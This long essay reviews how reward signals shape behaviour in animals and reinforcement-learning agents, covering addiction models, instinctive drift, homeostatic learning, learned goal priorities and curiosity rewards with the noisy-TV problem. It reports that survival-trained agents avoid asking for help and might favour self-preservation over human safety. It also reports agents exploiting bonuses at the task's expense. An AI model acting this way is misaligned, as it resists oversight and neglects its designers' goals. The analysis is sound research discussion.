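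In Redish's simulation, an alternative reward worth 20 points is at first much more attractive than the drug, but the drug's value overtakes it after 24 doses. The agents choose in proportion to value, so they gradually choose the drug more often as they gain experience with it. When the cost of each choice rises, they cut back on ordinary rewards almost twice as steeply as on the drug.

Redish predicted from the model that users become less sensitive to price over time, so paying people to abstain should work best early on. Redish also predicted that experienced animals should have a dopamine response to both the cue and the drug, whereas with a predicted natural reward, only the cue produces one. Redish cites an experiment that found both responses in rats trained with cocaine.

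The prediction about blocking has less support. If a light already predicts food and an experimenter adds a tone, an animal learns little about the tone because the food causes no prediction error. If cocaine always causes an error, as the prediction assumes, animals should learn about the added tone too. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in rats in 2007 and found that blocking did occur with cocaine.

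Redish also thought it highly unlikely that a drug's value grows without limit, because the body adapts. In one variant of the model, each dose makes dopamine 1% less effective. In the example above, the drug's value would then level off just below 60. That is still far above 10, so the model can explain addiction without unlimited growth.

Other critics doubt that dopamine explains so much. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility ('liking') and decision utility ('wanting')* points out that rats and people value heroin and cocaine very differently, which is hard to explain if both drugs work entirely through dopamine. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* suggests that such models may not match people's experience of addiction. Redish's own later work, *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008), treats addiction more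 broadly, as a malfunction of decision-making.

Robinson and Berridge count the 2004 model among those that derive a cue's pull entirely from past rewards, an assumption the salt result contradicts. Both accounts could be partly right, since the 2004 model concerns how a cue's value builds up over many doses and Robinson and Berridge's concerns how it changes in a moment. Neither shows that a strong pull must determine what a person does. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, argue that people can't directly control their dopamine system but may still control how it affects their actions, just as they can't choose what they see but can choose how to respond to it.

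### The Brelands' animals

A cue can draw some animals away from their task. Keller and Marian Breland trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for zoos, fairs and television, mostly with success, and described their failures in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961).

Keller and Marian Breland trained a pig to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" and gave it food after every four or five coins. At first it worked quickly. Over the following weeks it began to drop the coins on the way, root at them, toss them in the air and drop them again. Eventually it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough food for the day. The same thing happened with one pig after another, and making a pig hungrier made the problem worse.

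A raccoon that had to put two coins in a box spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without letting go, although this earned it nothing. The Brelands recognised the movements raccoons use to wash food, and they saw a pig make the movements pigs use for rooting. They called the pattern "instinctive drift" because the learned behaviour had moved towards the animal's instinctive way of handling food.

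Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) see the process as closer to Pavlovian learning, in which a cue triggers a response because of what it predicts, than to learning from the results of actions. On this reading, the pig rooted at the coins because they had come to predict food. This would also explain the effect of hunger, because in the κ model hunger increases the pull of every food cue, including the coins.

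These cases resemble goal capture more than goal drift, despite the Brelands' term. Some of their chickens learned to swing a small bat by pulling a loop from inside a cage. When the Brelands removed the cage, the chickens chased the ball all over the field, so the cage had to go back. Keeping the cue, the ball, out of reach solved the problem without retraining. The evidence is anecdotal, since the Brelands selected the cases and ran no comparison groups, but a failure that recurs in one pig after another is unlikely to be chance.

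### Attention to formerly rewarded colours

In people, a similar pull can slow a task slightly without displacing it. In *Value-driven attentional capture* (Anderson, Laurent and Yantis, 2011), 26 people searched for a red or green circle over 1,008 trials and reported the angle of a line inside it. One colour usually earned 5 cents and the other usually earned 1 cent. In the test that followed, they searched for the odd shape out, earned nothing, and knew that colour was irrelevant. On half of the trials, one of the other shapes was red or green.

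| Training | No rewarded colour | Low-reward colour | High-reward colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,008 trials | 665 ms | 673 ms | 681 ms |
| 240 trials, larger rewards | 667 ms | 675 ms | 682 ms |
| The same 240 trials, 4 to 21 days earlier | 614 ms | 624 ms | 630 ms |

The high-reward colour delayed responses by about 16 milliseconds but did not cause more errors. People who had not been trained showed no such delay, so the effect was not due to the perceptual salience of red and green.

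*Reward can modulate attentional capture, independent of top-down set* raises another possibility, that people had got used to looking for those colours because they had been the training targets. Anderson and colleagues had tested this with ten people who did the same training for a flat fee, and found no delay. That counts against the objection, but ten people is a small sample for detecting such a slight effect.

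Le, Watson and Le Pelley (2024), in *Effects of outcome revaluation on attentional prioritisation of reward-related stimuli*, avoided the problem by using colours that were never targets. A coloured circle showed which fruit a participant could win, and looking at the circle cancelled the prize. People still looked at the high-value colour more often. Telling them that the fruits had changed in value did not redirect their attention. When the two values had swapped, attention shifted only after people had won fruits under the new values. When the values had become equal, even winning fruits under the new values did not shift it. A rat short of salt, by contrast, needed no new experience. Perhaps a bodily need can change a cue's pull in a way that an instruction can't.

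The basic effect may also be less dependable than the early results suggested. *Distraction driven by reward history* (De Cesarei, Mastria and Codispoti, 2026) found no overall effect of a colour's past reward in 69 people. Rewarded colours slowed them only when the previous trial had contained an unrewarded colour. However, most participants had trained for symbolic money, and they had not needed colour to find their targets.

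### Which failures could occur in artificial agents

Redish's failure carries over most directly to artificial agents, because the model is itself a reinforcement learning agent. The failure doesn't require dopamine, only an error signal with a floor above zero. An ordinary reward bonus, like the one in the simulated addiction experiment, doesn't create such a floor, because the agent learns to predict the bonus and the value it assigns to the reward settles. With a floor, that value keeps growing and eventually exceeds any fixed task reward. A designer might introduce a floor by accident, for example with a rule meant to keep the agent learning. An error that stays positive after the agent has received the same reward hundreds of times would be the sign of a floor.

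An artificial agent has a κ only if its designers build one in. It could be useful in the hospital robot, which would otherwise have to learn from experience how much a charger is worth at each battery level. With κ tied to the battery gauge, a low battery would immediately make the charger attractive, even at a level the robot had never reached. The robot would return to its deliveries when κ fell. If the gauge stuck at empty, the robot would stay at the charger even though its learned values were correct, and retraining those values would not repair the gauge.

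The Brelands' failures depend more on biology. Dayan and Berridge explain that a cue triggers a Pavlovian response whether or not the response does any good. This saves an animal from having to discover a suitable action, but makes its behaviour inflexible. An agent that learns all its behaviour from reward should stop tossing coins about, because tossing them delays the reward. A robot with a built-in reflex to grasp anything shaped like a parcel could still get stuck as the raccoon did, and a larger delivery reward would not help if learning could not override the reflex.

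The attention effect could appear in any agent that learns from reward where to look and keeps the habit when its task changes. The delay would depend on how the agent perceives. An old cue could delay a robot by far more than 16 milliseconds if the robot has to point a single camera at one thing at a time, but might not delay one that processes the whole scene at once.

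## Changing priorities under a fixed higher goal

A hospital robot that gives charging a high priority only when its battery is low changes its immediate goal several times a day, but it should deliver more medicine than a robot that always gives charging the same priority. This is the strongest argument for affect-like signals. An agent pursues a lasting goal through lower ones, such as charging, delivering and avoiding hazards, and the importance of each depends on circumstances. Any fixed set of weights on these lower goals will therefore be wrong some of the time. The robot will waste hours at the charger if the weight on charging is always high, or run out of power in a corridor if it is always low. A signal that tracks the robot's needs can adjust the weights while the higher goal stays the same.

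The argument assumes that the signal measures the need correctly and fades once the agent has met that need. Homeostatic reinforcement learning defines reward in a way that ensures the signal fades. The argument also assumes that the higher goal is the designer's objective.

### Drive and set points

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive reward from an animal's need to keep quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar near their set points. The animal's internal state H is a list of such quantities, h₁, h₂ and so on, with set points h₁*, h₂* and so on. The drive is the distance of the internal state from the set points:

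D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m determine how steeply drive rises with each shortfall. If both are 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance. When an outcome changes the internal state by K, its reward is the reduction in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

An outcome that moves the animal away from its set points has a negative reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns from these rewards, treating the animal's internal condition as part of the state.

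Suppose n is 4 and m is 2, and hunger and thirst measure how far an animal is below its set points for food and water. The drive is then √(hunger⁴ + thirst⁴). A meal lowers hunger by 2 and a drink lowers thirst by 2.

| Hunger before the meal | Value of a meal, thirst at 0 | Value of a meal, thirst at 10 | Value of a drink, thirst at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| 8 | 28 | 12.4 | 28.2 |
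| 6 | 20 | 5.0 | 32.9 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.2 | 35.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.1 | 36.0 |
| 0 | −4 | −0.1 | 36.0 |

For an animal that isn't thirsty, a meal is worth 36 points at first, 4 points when hunger is nearly gone, and −4 points once eating overshoots the set point. Unlike a bonus that merely habituates, the meal regains its value when the animal gets hungry again. Thirst makes food less valuable at every level of hunger, which fits evidence that needs compete. If hunger and thirst both start at 10, a meal and a drink are worth the same. After one meal, a drink is worth more than twice as much as another meal, so the animal's priority changes without a rule for switching.

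If food and water are far apart, both needs grow during the walk between them, and this growth counts as negative reward. An animal that looks far enough ahead therefore has a reason to eat its fill before leaving. It could learn the switching margin that a designer would otherwise have to choose.

Homeostatic learning can also prompt an agent to act before it has a need. Keramati and Gutkin simulate an experiment in which rats received a cue followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days because the rats learned to warm up in response to the cue. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent learns the same response, since a small early deviation prevents a larger one later. Keramati and Gutkin argue that a factor like κ cannot explain this, because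 it amplifies an existing need and there is none when the cue appears. A robot that learned this way could charge before a long trip and avoid interrupting it.

### Why the reward keeps an agent near its set points

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent which maximises this reward also stays as close as possible to its set points, provided that it discounts the future. Suppose its drive takes the values D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on. Its return is

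(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each drive after D₀ appears once as a loss and again, a step later, as a slightly smaller gain. Collecting the terms gives

return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change its starting drive, D₀, and 1 − γ is positive. The policy with the highest return is therefore the one with the smallest discounted sum of drives.

Without discounting, the result fails. Suppose one route takes the drive from 10 to 4 and then 0, while another takes it from 10 up to 30, then down to 4 and 0. If γ is 1, both routes return 10 points, because the points lost when the drive rises are fully regained when it falls. An agent would be indifferent between them even if a drive of 30 were nearly fatal. If γ is 0.9, the direct route returns 9.6 points and the detour 6.64.

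The proof concerns the best policy, which an agent must survive long enough to learn. In one simulation, an agent started 30 units from its set point and moved one unit at a time. Steps away from the set point were punishing, so the agent became less likely to repeat them, and in a million trials it was never more than 40 units from the set point. But among 100,000 such agents, the largest deviation in 1,500 trials was 61 units. If a deviation of 45 were fatal, at least one of them would have died while learning.

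A designer must also decide whether having too much is as bad as having too little. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) points out that an agent that minimises its distance from a set point will try to return to it from either side, whereas an agent that minimises only its shortfall has no reason to reduce a surplus. For example, a robot with a set point of 80% charge might drive in circles to run down a full battery if it minimises distance, but not if it minimises only shortfall.

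### Learning the weights from survival

In homeostatic learning, the designer still chooses the set points and the shape of the drive. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead train an agent to work out when each lower goal matters. They call the resulting weights an "emotional preference", but do not claim that the agent feels anything.

Training has two stages. A controller first learns to act under any weighting of its objectives, such as energy and achievement. For each action, it predicts a separate long-term return for every objective. The researchers then freeze the controller and train an outer network that reads the current state s and sets the weights:

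w = e(s), where the weights are at least 0 and add up to 1

The controller takes the action a with the highest weighted return:

w₁Q₁(s, a, w) + w₂Q₂(s, a, w) + …

Here Q₁ and Q₂ are the predicted returns for the two objectives. The outer network gets a reward of 1 for each step the agent survives and 0 when the run ends. It gets no reward for energy or achievement.

Suppose an agent predicts that fetching a battery will add 8 points of energy and no achievement, while picking fruit will add 5 points of achievement and use 1 point of energy. With weights of 0.7 on energy and 0.3 on achievement, the battery scores 5.6 and the fruit 0.8. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the battery scores 0.8 and the fruit 4.4, so the agent switches to picking fruit. For simplicity, this example keeps the agent's predictions the same under both sets of weights.

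The outer network can only choose among behaviours that the controller has already learned. Liu and colleagues bound the survival value that an agent loses because of this restriction:

greatest loss ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × ε × V*

V* is the highest value that an unrestricted agent could have in any state. The error ε measures how far the ideal policy's action probabilities are from the nearest mixture of the controller's policies, in the state where that gap is largest. If the controller can produce the ideal action in every state, ε is 0 and no value is lost. The factor γ/(1 − γ) is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99, so Liu and colleagues conclude that long tasks require a more complete set of skills.

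In practice, the bound is of little use except when there is no loss. In the theorem's setting, there is always a best policy that picks a single action in each state, and the controller's policies do the same. The error in a state is therefore 0 if some weighting produces the best action and 2 if none does. With an error of 2, the bound exceeds V*, the most an agent can lose, whenever γ is above 1/3. A richer set of skills may well reduce the loss, but we can't tell by how much from the formula.

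### Learned, fixed and handcrafted weights

The main test world is a three-by-three grid with one fruit tree and one battery box. The agent starts with 6 units of energy and uses one per action. A battery refills its energy, and a fruit gives 5 achievement points. The run ends when the agent runs out of energy, which carries a penalty of 10 achievement points, or when it asks for help. The table gives averages over 200,000 runs.

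| Weights | Steps survived | Fruit collected | Requests for help per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 14.97 | 1.37 | 0.64 |
| Handcrafted: energy while a battery remains, then achievement | 14.53 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Handcrafted: mostly energy at 3 units or fewer, otherwise mostly achievement | 11.81 | 1.47 | 0.90 |
| Fixed: equal weights | 12.88 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Fixed: achievement only | 10.97 | 1.99 | 1.00 |
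| None: trained directly to survive | 16.00 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Equal weights were the best fixed weights for survival, and the learned weights beat them by about two steps. This supports the idea that changing lower priorities can serve a constant higher goal. The learned weights beat a good handcrafted rule by less than half a step. The network seems to have learned something close to that rule, since in 93% of the states where it put nearly all the weight on achievement, no battery was left.

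The agent trained directly for survival probably did as well as is possible in this environment. The initial charge lasts 6 steps and each battery adds at most 5, so if the box holds two batteries on average, an agent can survive at most 16 steps on average.

In one typical run, the learned weights favoured energy for about five steps, shifted to achievement after the agent collected a battery, and shifted back as the agent's energy ran low. The network has no memory, so its priorities persist only as long as the situation calls for them, unlike wariness, which can outlast a fright.

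A larger world added safety as an objective, with a danger zone that could end the run but sometimes contained batteries. The agent with learned weights survived for 14.81 steps, compared with 14.39 for the better handcrafted rule, 14.24 for the best fixed weights and 16.26 for the agent trained directly to survive. Run lengths varied so much that distinguishing a lead of 0.4 steps from chance would take several thousand runs per method. The agent with learned weights also spent more time in the danger zone than the directly trained one (0.61 steps against 0.44) and collected slightly fewer batteries, so the extra risk doesn't seem to have helped.

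### Balancing several needs

Other learning agents have kept more than one need near its set point. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that had to find two resources and limit its fatigue. The agent came close to its set point for one resource after about 6,000 training iterations and began to approach its set point for the other by 8,000. The agents in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) faced a harder conflict, because staying where one resource was plentiful met one need while the others grew. As the title indicates, a modular design helped.

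These agents learned from rewards that fell as they met each need. A language model can instead be told that a quantity should stay near a target, but it may not keep it there for long. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in ten runs of 100 steps per task. At each step the model chose how much to consume, then saw the resulting levels and rewards.

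Both models mostly kept a single need close to its target and waited when it was too high, but with two independent needs they sometimes drove one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini handled both needs well for about 40 steps, then overconsumed one and finished with it 227 units above its target of 100. In another, it raised its consumption of one need in steps of 5 units, from 15 to 325, and ended 10,978 units above the target. It kept the other need within about 10 units of its target throughout that run, so it had not simply become incoherent.

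Another task had no upper limits but gave diminishing returns, so it was best to divide effort between two objectives. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started out balanced, then put all its effort into one objective from step 11 and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint to keep the objectives balanced improved results but did not prevent such failures.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training may have taught the models to add objectives linearly. Under a simple sum, totals of 1,076 and 154 are as good as 615 each. If each objective is instead worth the square root of its total, the uneven result is worth about 45 and the even one about 50. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that models may fall back on maximising when uncertain, or may imitate their own earlier actions. Imitation fits the steady climb from 15 to 325 especially well. Removing the record of past actions,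 which the tasks did not require, would be an easy way to test this explanation.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often, because it presents selected runs without overall scores. Both models were also small ones from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

Lack of memory is an unlikely explanation, since the models had used only a small part of the text they could process. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports a similar result from Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into loops from which it rarely recovered. These collapses had no clear link to how full the model's context was. Because running a business is not a homeostatic task, this result supports the point about memory more than the point about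 balancing needs.

### When survival is the wrong goal

Liu and colleagues' agent kept its higher goal of survival, but few designers build a robot just to survive. If the designer of the fruit-picking agent wanted fruit, fixed weights on achievement would work better than the learned ones, yielding 1.99 fruits per run instead of 1.37. The learned agent probably collected fruit as a by-product of survival. Once the batteries were gone, picking fruit kept the run going, whereas energy-focused behaviour tended to end it with a request for help. In the larger world, the agent collected less fruit as its survival training progressed.

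The agent trained directly to survive almost never asked for help, which is a more serious warning. Asking for help ends the run, so survival training gives an agent no reason to ask and a reason not to ask early. Omohundro's chess robot protects itself only to win games, but for an agent trained to survive, self-protection is the goal. Liu and colleagues warn that a household robot of this kind might put its own preservation ahead of human safety.

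Liu and colleagues propose a minimum weight for safety, which could rise in dangerous situations. Judging by their results, a low minimum would probably achieve little. When the controller put all its weight on energy, it spent 0.77 steps per run in the danger zone. Moving a fifth of the weight to safety lowered this only to 0.66, because the energy in a battery could still outweigh the danger. Forbidding certain actions outright, which they also suggest, would give firmer protection.

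A better choice of higher goal would remove some of these problems. If the outer network earned points for medicines that reached the right patients, it would learn to give weight to charging only as far as charging helped deliveries. But the designer would have to define successful delivery correctly, because a network trained on a faulty measure would learn to shift its priorities to score well on that measure. Even if the higher goal were right, the network could choose unsuitable weights in situations unlike those it trained on.

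### Misread and moving set points

Homeostatic regulation can also fail when the goal is sound but the agent misjudges what will meet its needs. An animal has to estimate what food will do for it before digesting it, largely from taste and smell. Keramati and Gutkin note that their proof holds only if these estimates are right on average. They suggest that animals seek saccharin, which has no calories, because its taste makes them overestimate how much it will reduce their hunger.

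Very tasty food may also carry a bonus that has nothing to do with need. Suppose the animal in the earlier example has no hunger or thirst, and a new food gives it 8 points on top of the usual reward. The animal would lose 4 points by eating an ordinary meal but gains 4 by eating this one, so it eats and ends up 2 units above its set point. It would lose 4 points by eating another, even with the bonus, so it stops. Keramati and Gutkin show that, for this form of drive, a bonus of T for a food that supplies K units has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), here 8/4 = 2. The bonus also has the same effect as an internal gauge that reads 2 units too low.

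This makes the fault hard to diagnose from behaviour. A robot that regularly overcharges may have a stray bonus in its reward, a set point that is too high or a faulty battery gauge, and each needs a different repair. A designer would have to compare the gauge with an independent measurement and inspect the reward and set point directly.

Set points may also move with experience. Keramati and Gutkin keep them fixed, but suggest that adaptive ones could explain drug tolerance, in which the body comes to treat a higher level as normal. Some adaptation is useful, for example if a robot's battery ages and it needs a larger reserve. However, a robot whose set point follows its recent average charge could overshoot slightly, adopt the higher level as normal and overshoot again. Its drive would stay low and its regulation would look successful, even as charging took up more and more of the day.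 To prevent this, a designer could tie the set point to the charge its deliveries require rather than to its past charge levels.

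## Curiosity and novelty rewards

A homeostatic agent gets feedback whenever one of its needs changes, so it can learn something at almost every step. Many tasks give an agent much less to learn from. If a hospital robot earns 10 points for a delivery and nothing before that, it learns nothing useful until it happens to reach the ward, which could take a very long time. Designers therefore often add an intrinsic reward for exploring, so that the total reward at step t is

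rₜ = eₜ + iₜ

where eₜ is the extrinsic reward and iₜ the intrinsic one. The intrinsic reward should fade once the robot knows the hospital, but whether it does depends on what it pays for.

### Six ways to reward exploration

The simplest method is to count visits. If the agent has visited state s n(s) times, including this one, it receives

i = 1/√n(s)

The agent receives 1 point for its first visit to a state, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. Counting visits works poorly for a robot with a camera, which almost never sees exactly the same image twice. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced pseudo-counts, which avoid this problem by using a model to estimate how common each observation is. The method calculates an effective count from how much that estimate rises when the agent sees the observation again.

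A prediction-error reward pays the agent for being wrong about what happens next:

i = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here φ(x) is a list of numbers that describes observation x, and f predicts the next description from the present observation and action. The reward is the squared distance between the predicted description and the description of what the agent observes next.

Random network distillation, from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaces the prediction of the future with an artificial task. One neural network, g, has random settings that never change. Another, ĝ, learns to imitate its output on the observations the agent collects:

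i = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖²

ĝ matches the output of g more closely on images like those it has trained on, so a large error indicates that the image is new, even though the output of g has no meaning in itself.

Learning progress is the improvement in the agent's model:

i = (error of the old model) − (error of the updated model)

with both errors measured on the same data. An agent that is always wrong by the same amount earns nothing.

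Information gain measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If q(w) is the probability it gave to a possible world w beforehand, and p(w) the probability it gives afterwards, then

i = Σ p(w) log₂[p(w)/q(w)]

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a door being locked or unlocked for the night. It earns 1 bit of reward the first time it tries the door and nothing if it tries again that night.

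Empowerment is the largest amount of information that the agent's next few actions could carry about what it will then observe:

i = max I(A; O)

where A is the sequence of actions, O is the final observation, I is the mutual information between them, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random. A robot at a junction from which it can reliably reach four different places has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If it is stuck in a lift and nothing it does makes a difference, its empowerment is 0. Unlike the other rewards, empowerment pays for having options, whether or not the agent learns anything.

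| Reward | In a building the robot knows well | At a screen of random pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | Fades slowly | Depends on what the robot counts |
| Prediction error | Fades if the building is predictable | Never fades |
| Random network distillation | Fades | Fades as ĝ learns that kind of picture |
| Learning progress | Fades | Fades |
| Information gain | Fades | Fades once the robot knows the odds |
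| Empowerment | Persists | Zero, or persists if the robot controls the screen |

When a robot is rewarded based on visit counts, how long it watches a screen depends on what it counts. In the earlier example of a screen in the depot, one more step of watching was worth the delay if it earned more than 0.9 points. A robot that counts its visits to the depot gets 1 point for the first step and 0.71 for the second, so it watches once and leaves. A robot that counts pictures gets 1 point for every new picture, so it stays for as long as the pictures are new.

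### From Schmidhuber to deep networks

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber originally used prediction error itself as the curiosity reward in 1991. This soon caused problems in random environments, so another of his papers that year rewarded reductions in the error instead. Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer developed this second approach, known as learning progress, further in 2007.

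Learning progress was hard to use at scale because the agent must keep measuring how much each new experience improves its model. In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues returned to plain prediction error, using deep neural networks. They computed the error on features that help identify the agent's own actions, so that the agent would ignore changes unrelated to those actions, such as leaves moving in the wind.

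In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments with this kind of reward and no task reward. The agents with Pathak's features scored more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, each brick the agent hits makes the pattern of remaining bricks less familiar, so a curious agent collects points as a by-product. It also avoids losing, because a new game starts with the same familiar wall of bricks. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random ones. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often works in games because their designers use novelty to lead players towards the goal. Places such as hospital corridors are not designed this way, so curiosity may be less useful there.

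These early results are now mainly of historical interest, but prediction error is still competitive. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards by how useful the resulting experience was for later tasks. Rewards based on prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress did best as a group. Simple prediction error did particularly well in Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, although the best method there reached only 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task.

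### The noisy-TV problem

The trouble with prediction error has become known as the noisy-TV problem. It arises as follows.

1. The agent predicts what it will observe next and receives its error as a reward.
2. In most places, its predictions improve with experience, so the reward fades.
3. A television that changes channels at random stays unpredictable, however much the agent watches.
4. The television therefore goes on paying after everything else has stopped.
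5. A learning agent returns to whatever pays, so it goes back to the television.

Suppose the hospital robot earns 2 points for its first visit to a new corridor, 1 for the second, 0.5 for the third and so on, but earns 1 point every time it looks at the television. The corridor is more rewarding at first, but the television is more rewarding from the third visit on. A better predictor would only make the corridor's reward fall faster.

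Even a perfect model doesn't help, because its expected error equals the randomness of the event. The event doesn't have to be random, though. A robot that can't see a lift's control panel may be drawn to the lift as strongly as to a television, because it can't predict the lift's movements. Of the four causes of prediction error that Burda and colleagues list, only too little experience is a good reason to explore. The others are randomness, a model that is too simple or lacks information, and a failure of the learning process.

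*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests Schmidhuber's two rewards, prediction error and learning progress, on an agent that moves around a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Half of the cells always show the same pattern of 200 binary digits, and the other half show a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the model's error on the predictable half averaged 7.11 with the prediction-error reward and 2.94 with the learning-progress reward. Guessing one-half for every digit gives an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error had learned practically nothing about the predictable half.

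### The maze and Montezuma's Revenge

Burda and colleagues did not notice the problem in their games, so they built a test for it. An agent started in one room of a nine-room maze and received 1 point for reaching the farthest room. With this reward alone, it never found that room. With a prediction-error reward added, it typically learned to reach the room every time.

The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Pathak's features also failed here, because the agent's own actions now caused the noise. Learning slowed drastically, but when the experiment ran long enough, the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

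Later that year, the problem appeared in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to find keys and open doors across 24 rooms. The test version sometimes repeats the agent's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway can't tell which room it will be in next. The agent with a prediction-error reward ended up going back and forth between two rooms.

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye |
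|---|---|---|
| No intrinsic reward | 2,497 | 105 |
| Prediction error | 400 | 33 |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | 8,666 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 69,571 |

In these two games, agents with the wrong kind of curiosity reward did worse than agents with none. Random network distillation avoided the trap because its reward depends only on what the agent currently sees, and both rooms soon became familiar. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modified the method to make its bonuses more consistent.

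Once the agent with random network distillation had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, walked between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such situations stay novel because they are hard to get into and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

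The way the researchers calculated the intrinsic return may have contributed. They let it continue after a lost game so that the agent would still try difficult moves. An agent that lost therefore missed little curiosity reward beyond what it could have earned in the time it needed to get back. That makes sense in a game, where an agent can start again, but a robot drawn to the top of a staircase may fall and be too damaged to continue. The observation is informal, and the researchers did not measure how often the behavior occurred, but it shows that an agent can still be drawn to the few places where a reward has not faded, even after it has faded almost everywhere else.

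### Temporary distraction and a changed best policy

The agent in the maze and the robot at the screen both neglect their task, but possibly for different reasons. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) distinguish two problems in *BAMDP Shaping*. An intrinsic reward may mislead an agent's exploration, so that it wastes time before it finds the task reward. Or the policy that earns the most intrinsic and task reward combined may neglect the task, so even a perfect learner would abandon it.

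The hospital robot can have either problem. In the earlier example, watching the screen forever was worth 10 points, more than a delivery, so more training would only make the robot watch the screen more reliably. If the designer raises the delivery reward from 10 points to 12, the delivery is worth 10.8 and the best policy is to deliver. But a robot that has not yet found the ward hasn't learned that a delivery earns 12 points, and it may still spend weeks at the screen.

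The maze mainly shows temporary distraction, since some agents eventually settled on the goal. Montezuma's Revenge is harder to classify, because the agent that went back and forth between two rooms may have been maximising its combined reward, or it may never have found the larger rewards further on. To find out, researchers could take an agent that already plays well and continue training it on the combined reward. If it gave up scoring points to go back and forth between the rooms, the combined reward would be the cause.

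Lidayan and colleagues give two examples of a bonus changing the best policy. In one, an agent chose among 100 levers, only one of which gave points, at 10 per pull. The agent also received a bonus for variety, equal to ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls. It found the right lever but kept pulling others too, which was the best policy under the combined reward. If one pull in ten goes to a wrong lever, the agent loses an average of 1 point per step but gains a bonus of at least 3.

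In the other example, a car in a valley must rock back and forth to build enough speed to reach a flag on the hill. It loses 1 point per step until it gets there. The researchers added a bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley, which helped the car get further uphill early in training. Later it learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it would have ended the bonus.

Intrinsic reward can change which policy is best or distract the agent while it learns, and these two problems need different remedies. Some forms of intrinsic reward provably preserve the task's best policy, but the agent may still be distracted for a long time before learning it. An intrinsic reward that fades over time limits the distraction, but until it fades, the best policy under the combined reward may still include a detour from the task.

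### The alarm environment

An agent can usually recover from a distraction if it has enough time, but *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) presents an environment in which it can't. The agent has no task, so the question is whether an intrinsic reward leads to good exploration.

A machine has an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the machine starts, the agent makes one permanent choice:

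- Inspect: the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and its display then stays off.
- Play: the machine does not reveal this, but its display stays on and responds to the agent's buttons with digits and colours.

In play mode, the agent's button determines the digit and a fair coin determines the colour. The agent knows this rule from the start, so it has nothing to learn from the display. In both modes, the display and the alarm alternate, and the agent always observes whether the alarm is ringing.

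Inspecting is the better way to explore. An agent that inspects misses no information by not watching the display, because it could generate the same sort of digits and colours by tossing a coin. An agent that plays misses the answer and can't replace it that way. However long the agent waits, the alarm might still ring later, and in the worst case its best guess about the answer is no better than chance.

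Viteri and colleagues worked out which choice earns the most under each reward.

A count reward favours play because the display produces more variety. There are four possible observations, numbered 0 to 3. After inspecting, the agent sees almost only zeros, and each gives less reward than the last. Over 100 steps it collects about 20 points, compared with about 30 if it plays and always presses the button that produces a 2 or a 3. The researchers prove that every optimal policy skips inspection if the agent adds up its reward over 64 steps or more.

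Surprise, a form of prediction error, favours play because of the coin. The reward is −log₂ of the probability that the agent gave to what it then observed. Each colour has a probability of one-half, so the display gives a reward of 1 bit every time, forever, while the blank display gives none. This is the noisy-TV problem, except that the agent has a perfect model of the display and permanently gives up an answer to watch it. The agent prefers play for every discount factor between 0 and 1.

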